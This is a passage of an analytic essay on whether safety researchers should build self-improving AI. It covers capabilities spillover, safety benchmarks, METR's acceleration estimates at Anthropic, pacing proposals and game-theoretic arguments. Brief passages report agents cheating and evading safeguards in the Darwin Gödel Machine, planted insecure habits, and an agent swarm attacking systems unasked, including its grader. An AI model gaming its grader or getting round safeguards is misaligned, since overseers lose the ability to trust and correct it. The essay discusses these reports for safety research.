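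Clune and his co-authors disclosed more about the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the agents' cheating and the safeguards. The comparison is a little unfair because a product announcement is partly an advertisement, and Flint is not very dangerous. Recursive says Flint may need more guidance than the larger models that companies keep private. But a small, fairly harmless model is a good place to start a safety norm. If Recursive described its safety tests and the limits on the Eureka Machine alongside Flint's benchmark scores, other start-ups would have an example to follow.

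Recursive did publish Flint's weights, the trained values of its parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so outside researchers can test the model. But the company can't withdraw the weights if researchers find a problem, or stop other people from removing whatever safeguards the model has. The release did not include the Eureka Machine, which is more informative about the risks of self-improvement.

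### Money, competition and who stays

The company's founders may not be free to set their own norms. Investors who supply $650 million expect a return, and a competitor may build such a system first if the company pauses. A founder who wants six more months of safety tests has to justify the delay to investors who paid for speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper could declare that none of its authors had a financial interest in the products it evaluated, which Recursive's founders can't say about Flint. There is no public evidence that money has changed Clune's or Rocktäschel's decisions, but they now have a financial reason for optimism that they didn't have as academics.

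Selection may have a larger effect than pressure. People who think the risks are too great tend not to start such companies. The risks were a big reason Kenneth Stanley was not working on AI in 2024. If people like him leave and more hopeful people stay, the remaining builders will set looser norms than the field as a whole would choose, even if nobody changes their mind. This is also one of the better arguments for building, because if Clune persuades worried researchers to join, they could make the builders more cautious. But they would have to stay worried after joining and have enough power to slow their employer down.

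Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to be heard. If someone at a frontier laboratory has to leave to be heard, working there does not guarantee much influence over the field's norms. But people may listen to a former insider more than to someone who never worked at such a company, so the time inside may not have been wasted. One resignation can't show which effect is larger. Others have tried to be heard without resigning. AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed new laws.

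### Can outsiders write workable rules?

Supporters of building can fairly reply that outsiders may be freer to speak but may also know too little to write rules that work. Suppose a government required a person to approve every change that a self-improving system makes to itself. This might be practical for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which made 80 new agents in two weeks, but useless for a system that made thousands a day, because the reviewers would soon approve everything without reading it. Someone who has run such a system would probably see the problem sooner than someone who hasn't. Sheth and colleagues' demands are vague, which also suggests that good intentions are not enough to write workable rules.

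However, outsiders can be precise if builders publish enough about their work. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, including 90 whose researchers described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice more and tested the results independently, so in most cases the improvement might have come from a lucky run.

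The studies' evidence was weakest for the claim that makes a system recursive, that it gets better at improving itself. Researchers made this claim in 26 studies but fairly compared an earlier improvement procedure with a later one in only four. In a fair comparison, both procedures get the same starting agent and the same budget, and researchers compare the resulting agents. Otherwise, the later procedure may look better only because it started with a better agent. Chen and colleagues turned this and similar requirements into a reporting standard that matches each claim to the evidence it needs. Readers can check whether a paper meets the standard, and writing the standard did not require building a self-improving system.

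The standard concerns the quality of evidence, but governments would need something like it for safety. A law about systems that get better at improving themselves is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which systems those are.

The results also show that builders who know the details don't automatically adopt good norms. Some set a good example. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times and published all the logs. Builders of similar systems could do the same, but repeating a long experiment is expensive, and a single impressive result is often enough to get attention.

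Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders than inexperience. Chen and colleagues could read the papers they assessed, and the security researchers who planted insecure habits in the Darwin Gödel Machine could download its code. Anyone writing good rules for the Eureka Machine would have to know what it can change, how often it does so, and how it has cheated or failed. Clune and Rocktäschel are in a good position to find out. They could publish the answers, or a government could send in auditors, as Sheth and colleagues recommend. Another safety-minded engineer at the company would help to set the field's norms only if they could tell outsiders what the company had learned.

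## How much does this work speed up dangerous capabilities?

A safety-minded engineer who works on a self-improving system, at Recursive or anywhere else, may make it more capable as well as safer. Capabilities spillover is the speed-up of general AI capability caused by work done for the sake of safety. It can happen through four channels:

- published methods, when other people read a paper and use its technique for their own purposes;
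- shared code, which saves them the trouble of rebuilding the system;
- trained people, who take their skills to a company that wants faster AI;
- proof that something works, which can persuade a company to spend money on an idea it would otherwise have considered too risky.

Publishing less can mostly close the first two channels, but not the others. Researchers still remember what they learned when they change jobs, and a company that hears a method works may look for it even if it has no details.

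### A simple model

Spillover has to be weighed against the safety benefit. As an illustration, suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in $D$ months and adequate safety methods in $S$ months. If safety comes later, the world spends $G = S - D$ months in danger. Now suppose that a project brings dangerous systems forward by $a$ months and adequate safety forward by $b$ months. The dangerous period becomes

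$$G' = (S - b) - (D - a) = G + a - b.$$

The project helps only when $b$ exceeds $a$.

Suppose dangerous systems are 60 months away and adequate safety is 72 months away, so the dangerous period lasts 12 months. One team publishes a tool that finds jailbreaks. It brings adequate safety forward by two months ($b$), but companies learn little from it about making models more capable, so it brings dangerous systems forward by only half a month ($a$). The dangerous period shrinks to 10.5 months. Another team publishes a self-improving coding agent, with code and an honest account of how the agent cheated. The account brings safety forward by one month, but companies copy the method, which brings dangerous systems forward by four. In this case, the dangerous period grows from 12 months to 15.

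These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a team can change. If the second team published its account of the cheating and withheld the method, $a$ might fall to 0.5 and $b$ only to 0.8, and the project would do slightly more good than harm. Secrecy works less well inside a frontier laboratory, because the laboratory can use the method itself while outsiders learn nothing about safety. Scale tends to raise both numbers, because a bigger run is more likely to produce something worth copying and to show failures that small systems don't have.

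Early work may have a small $b$ if the problems it is meant to solve don't exist yet. But losing a month early on may do less harm than losing one later, when more people are working on safety and have better systems to study.

The model leaves out at least one important effect of acceleration, which is that some safety research requires nearly dangerous systems and so happens sooner if those systems arrive sooner. This should count towards $b$. It makes acceleration less harmful than it first appears, but still harmful if safety loses more time than it gains.

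### The precedent of human feedback

The best-documented dispute about whether safety work speeds up AI capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch.

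Christiano has since defended the research. When he began, most of the researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems that would remain if it worked. He thought somebody had to implement the basic solution first. Building it would also test predictions about how it would fail, and the same components are needed for more ambitious safety proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge.

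Christiano also thinks the harm was small. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their contribution to be a small part of total progress. Other training methods worked nearly as well, and he thinks companies would have adopted this one anyway when they needed it. Avoiding it might even have backfired. If models had seemed less capable than they were, people would have invested less for a while and then rushed to catch up, and he considers slower, steadier growth safer.

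One critic replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model family it came from. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free, convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

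Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, behaved so erratically at launch that the critic called it economically unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, human feedback may have been what made chatbots fit to sell. But another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without human feedback, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

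Both sides estimated $a$. Christiano guessed that all his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at eight to sixteen weeks and credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make the method's share at least four to eight weeks. None of these figures were measured, and they depend heavily on how much faster AI develops when investors spend more.

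Christiano's rule that safety research contributes little to total progress is probably right for an average project, but the average can mislead. Most safety papers never affect a product, while this one helped launch ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS called the fastest-growing consumer application in history. A researcher who hopes everyone will adopt their method should consider how much that would speed up dangerous capabilities.

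The safety benefits also came later than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but later judged that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that researchers could have waited and spent the time on approaches that worked at smaller scale. Someone who builds a small open-ended system to prepare for larger ones could also underestimate the scale needed for useful results.

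### Telling safety progress from general progress

Estimating $b$ requires a way to tell whether AI has become safer or only more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks could do this. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They first gave each model a capability score, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that no benchmark counted more because of its units. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component or $PC_1$. The score of model $i$ is

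$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks for the 26 chat models they studied. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

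| What the benchmark should test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Methods for supervising AI on very hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
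| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table tracked capability about as closely as a capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then claim that it had made AI safer.

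The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of research subject. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for language models. The correlation was only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

These results favour some open-ended safety tools. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so developers can't expect to solve the problem that Rainbow Teaming addresses just by making models bigger. But the study only compares models' capabilities with their safety scores, so it doesn't measure how much safety research makes models more capable. A research team could improve a safety score unrelated to capability and still publish a training trick that speeds up everyone's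 work.

Later studies have made safety scores look even harder to interpret. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' data to compare benchmarks that had passed their test. Apart from three jailbreak benchmarks, many of these barely correlate with one another, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks that should measure the same thing often ranked models differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

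*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Models' scores on that measure correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly cleared correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. This is a reason for some caution about Ren and colleagues' exact figures too, which come from only 26 models.

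More capable models aren't reliably safer either. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its tendency to behave safely. So safety work is still necessary, but a builder who claims that $b$ exceeds $a$ needs better evidence than a higher score on one safety benchmark.

### From open-ended search to faster AI development

In 2019, Clune presented spillover as an advantage of research on AI-generating algorithms. He expected the research to produce many innovations that could be "ported to the manual path" of designing AI piece by piece. He wrote that algorithms for finding better network designs and training tasks would be useful even if nobody ever built a complete AI-generating algorithm.

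*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) cites Clune's 2019 paper for the idea that learned designs eventually replace hand-made ones, and applies it to AI agents. In its system, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 looks at an archive of earlier agents, proposes an interestingly different one and writes it as a program. GPT-4 checks twice that the design is new, and the system then tests the agent and adds it to the archive with its score. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model.

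After 30 rounds, the best agent got 53.4% of a set of mathematics problems right, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. On reading comprehension it scored 79.4 out of 100, compared with 65.8. The gain was much smaller in science, where it got 34.6% right compared with 31.6%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had too little knowledge of science for a better design to help much. Agents found using one set of mathematics problems also beat the human designs on two others, by 25.9 and 13.2 percentage points.

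The archive helped as researchers on open-endedness would expect. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent used an elaborate feedback system that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well at first. Hu and Clune later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, and other researchers based the Mendel Gödel Machine on it.

MAP-Elites, the 2015 algorithm that Clune co-invented and Rainbow Teaming adapted, also influenced work at Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI companies. The company's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and a database of good programs supplies the starting points for more changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system manages that database with techniques such as MAP-Elites or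 separate "islands" of programs that evolve partly on their own.

AlphaEvolve has improved the development of AI itself. It made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It made another calculation, which many language models use, as much as 32.5% faster. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

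A 1% saving on a 100-day training run is one day, so none of this amounts to an explosion of progress. But such savings add up, and use of the system has grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-processing models. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that any Google Cloud customer can use it.

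It is unclear how much of this should count as spillover from open-endedness research. Gemini's programming skill and Google's automatic tests surely account for much of the result, and the published figures don't separate their contribution from the archive's. The best evidence that the archive matters comes from *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same kind. *CodeEvolve* compares MAP-Elites with a simpler rule that keeps only the highest-scoring programs, and reports that the system needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results on mathematical problems. The technique has also spread through shared code. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) adapts OpenEvolve, an openly available system with a similar archive, to write faster code for the chips that run AI.

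### Was safety the purpose?

Little of this work began as safety research. Clune's main aim in 2019 was to find a path to general AI, and he discussed safety near the end of the paper. Hu and colleagues ran the agents' code in isolated containers, inspected it by hand and warned users about the risks. But they rewarded agents only for performance, while noting that a search could also select for safety. They acknowledged that their method might speed up the development of general AI, but said the debate over whether that was wise was outside the paper's scope.

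AlphaEvolve wasn't mainly a safety project either, but Google DeepMind lists safety measures for its most advanced models among the system's uses. It also thanks Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who reviewed Clune's 2019 paper, for helping to lead applications of AlphaEvolve. The company doesn't report how much those safety measures improved, so we can't compare the improvement with the 23% and 1% figures.

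Some of the researchers have also done work mainly for safety, such as Rainbow Teaming and the list of open problems by Ecoffet and colleagues. Neither introduced a more powerful version of open-ended search, so both probably have a better ratio of $b$ to $a$ than Meta Agent Search. A safety researcher who wants to work on open-endedness can choose projects like these.

Ren and colleagues warn that people tend to label work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it. This is a real danger with open-ended AI. If a safety-minded engineer builds a better self-improving agent and adds a sandbox, the work mainly gives other people a better agent to copy.

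### The defenders' replies

The basic ingredients of this work were already public. Evolutionary search is decades old, and MAP-Elites was published ten years before AlphaEvolve. But researchers who present a paper as original can't easily also argue that it told nobody anything new. Hu and colleagues described searching for agents written in code as "unexplored yet promising", then showed that it worked and released their code.

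The reply is much stronger for someone starting now. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues found that 74% of the papers had appeared in 2026. Their search favoured recent papers, so the field may have grown less than this figure suggests. Even so, one more variation on a known method will probably do little to speed up dangerous capabilities, and it will probably teach little about safety unless it tests something the others didn't.

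Defenders also point out that universities have too little computing power to build anything dangerous, but companies with far more can use the methods that universities publish. Clune argued in 2019 that AI-generating algorithms would improve as computing power grew, so a method with modest results at a university may do much more in a company's data centre. Hu and colleagues thought publishing was beneficial partly because it would show people that anyone with paid access to a language model could program a powerful search of this kind without expensive hardware.

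The growth of AI-run research in 2026 has weakened this reply most. According to an Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it adopted by May 2026, but people still had to choose which problems were worth working on. METR, an independent evaluator, has also estimated that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. When AI can quickly implement and test ideas, a company can try many more of those that academics publish. If such a company mainly lacks good research directions, a small experiment that points to one could be worth more to it than the academics' computers.

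The last reply is that early warning is worth some acceleration. If a small system shows people a danger three years before a large one could cause a disaster, losing a few weeks may be a good trade. Human feedback is again a difficult case. ChatGPT, which was trained with it, made the public aware of what AI could do, but it made investors aware too, and the critic thought that having more companies in the race would make regulation harder. A warning adds to $b$ only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

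General warnings have also lost much of their value. In 2019, few people had considered that an algorithm might produce general AI by itself, so Clune could reasonably think that society needed to hear about it. By 2026, companies were openly trying to build self-improving AI, and Recursive had released Flint, a model that its research system had helped create. These companies would learn little about the danger from another demonstration that self-improvement works, and the demonstration might help them build self-improving AI.

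More specific warnings are still useful. Chen and colleagues found that very little research measures self-improvement well enough for governments to rely on the results. A team could make those measurements, or report exactly how an agent got around its safeguards, without publishing a better way to build agents.

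## Will frontier laboratories build such systems whatever safety researchers do?

Frontier laboratories already use AI for much of their AI research, and both sides of the debate over whether safety researchers should build open-ended systems draw on this fact. Clune argues that self-improving AI is coming anyway, so careful people should help to build it. A critic can agree that it is coming but conclude that they shouldn't, because a safety researcher who builds one more open-ended system changes little if the laboratories will go ahead regardless.

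Clune's argument and the critic's depend on different versions of this claim. Clune has to assume that the laboratories will certainly build such systems but will still take advice on how. If safety researchers couldn't change what the laboratories build or how, joining them would make no more difference than abstaining. The critic has to assume that the laboratories will ignore a safety researcher's system. But then they won't copy its methods either, so the critic can't also object strongly to capabilities spillover.

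### What the laboratories are doing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by its model, Claude. Anthropic admits that counting lines of code overstates the gain. It also tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

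Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, but did not try the unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

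The main publishable evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which made the later rise look steeper.

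METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck to progress, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

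Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal for predicting whether the speed-up will continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have helped show whether a company that presents itself as careful spends its resources that way.

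Anthropic's public statements have lagged behind its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a best estimate just below 2 and listed a higher figure as plausible. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from models at that time was low. In an amended share-offering filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

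A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, shows why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Call these rates $g_C$ and $g_A$. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, the new growth rate of algorithmic efficiency must be

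$$g_A' = 2(g_C + g_A) - g_C = 2g_A + g_C.$$

Dividing by $g_A$ gives a speed-up of $2 + g_C/g_A$. If training compute had been growing between half as fast and just as fast as algorithmic efficiency, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is about Cotra's figure.

But researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without more compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Tenfold is therefore a plausible but very uncertain estimate of the labour needed.

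If it is about right, a university group that builds an open-ended system now contributes a smaller share of total progress than it once did. This helps Clune's side, since the group probably does less harm. But the group also falls behind faster, and may learn about a kind of system that the laboratory has already replaced.

Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company attributed one unusually good model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray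 Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps people build new models. The October figures are better evidence of how fast the company was moving, because they come from an internal index rather than an executive's impression. But neither statement suggests that Google DeepMind intends to stop using AI to improve AI.

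### Fixed targets and open questions

Little of this is open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define the term. In Anthropic's speed exercise, people choose the goal and the tests in advance. METR's estimate also covers tasks with clear goals, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to messier work.

Anthropic calls some of Claude's coding tasks "open-ended", meaning that the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, but the search still ends once Claude finds it. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

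An Anthropic experiment on AI safety came closer to open-endedness. A team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could choose their methods but not their aim, and a project whose score can't pass 100% will eventually stop producing surprising results.

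A fully automated laboratory would also have to decide what to study. To test this judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But in 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

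There is less support for the premise that somebody will build powerful open-ended systems than for the premise that somebody will use AI to build better AI. AlphaEvolve does keep a varied archive of programs, although it scores them with fixed tests, and Recursive openly plans to reach superintelligence through open-ended algorithms. But if the largest laboratories reach it mainly by automating ordinary research, a safety researcher who spends years on archives and novelty filters may be preparing for the wrong system. This would change if the laboratories let AI choose its own research problems. Anthropic thinks models may eventually acquire good research judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

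### Is it inevitable?

Anthropic says in its June essay that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for a way to slow down together, which suggests that they doubted their employers would do it alone.

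Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

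The September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

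*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments could also block risky training. But Amodei calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. He treats powerful AI as almost certain to arrive, but thinks people can choose when.

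Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when the person proposing the plan runs the company that is winning the race. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford expensive audits more easily than a start-up can. But a waiting period before each stronger model can help build the next would probably hurt the leading company most.

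Another objection concerns Anthropic's strategy, which is Clune's argument on a much larger scale. Amodei says the company tries to start a "race to the top", in which a careful and successful builder pushes others to copy its safety practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leader, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

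Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and thinks the standard at the top is still far too low. If good practices spread nearly as well from a company in second place, as Amodei partly admits, Anthropic could do most of the good without leading. This is a strong objection. METR's estimate shows how much a company can speed up while its chief executive is asking the industry to slow down, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic sped up its rivals.

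People have held back technologies before. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers held off until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. This is a hopeful example because researchers asked for the delay themselves. But most of them depended on public grants, so funders could enforce the new rules, and few had investors waiting for a product. The pause also lasted only months, which makes it a better precedent for Amodei's waiting periods than for a ban.

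Anthropic offers a different example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but it sees several ways the comparison fails. Companies can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many innocent uses. The institutions and trust behind arms control took decades to build. A company that secretly carried on could also take the lead, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. Even the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

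These differences make a halt difficult but don't show that it is impossible. Clune's claim of inevitability is much more convincing if it means that somebody will eventually build self-improving AI than if it means that the current laboratories must do so in the next few years.

### Conitzer's game

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has used game theory to examine what a laboratory should do if it expects a rival to start recursive self-improvement. In his game, two players, which might be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but each start also does an expected harm of $r$ to *both* players, measured on the same scale as the benefit.

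Suppose first that two starts do twice as much harm as one. One player's results are then as follows, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | The other starts | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| **You abstain** | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting raises your result by $1-r$ whatever the other player does, from $-r$ to $1-2r$ if they start and from $0$ to $1-r$ if they abstain. So starting is better for you whenever $r$ is below 1. But if both players start, each gets $1-2r$, which is better than the $0$ each gets if both abstain only when $r$ is below $\tfrac12$.

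When $r$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When $r$ is above 1, a player who starts loses more than it gains, so both should abstain.

Suppose self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. Starting it a second time then adds no risk.

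| | The other starts | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | $1-r$ | $1-r$ |
| **You abstain** | $-r$ | $0$ |

If the other player abstains, starting still benefits you only when $r$ is below 1. But if the other player starts, starting gains you 1 however large $r$ is, because you'll suffer the harm anyway. So when $r$ is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, where neither player can do better by changing course alone. Either both start or both abstain, and both players prefer the second. Conitzer's three values of $r$ give these results.

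| Harm | If harms add up | If harms don't add up |
|---|---|---|
| $r=\tfrac14$ | Both start and gain ½ | Both start and gain ¾ |
| $r=\tfrac34$ | Both start and lose ½, a Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain ¼ |
| $r=\tfrac32$ | Both abstain and get 0 | Either both start and lose ½, or both abstain and get 0 |

Only the bottom right cell fits the argument that a laboratory should start because others will. When $r$ is below 1, a laboratory has reason to start even if nobody else does. When $r$ is $\tfrac32$ and the harms add up, it should abstain even if it is certain its rival will start.

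Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second start adds a fraction $s$ of the harm done by the first. If a rival has already started, starting gets you $1-(1+s)r$ and abstaining gets you $-r$, so starting is better only if $sr$ is below 1. If a second start adds half as much harm as the first, the argument that others will do it anyway works when $r$ is between 1 and 2 and fails when $r$ is above 2. A laboratory that uses the argument therefore has to believe that self-improvement is dangerous enough to avoid if no rival had started, but that its own system would add little to the danger.

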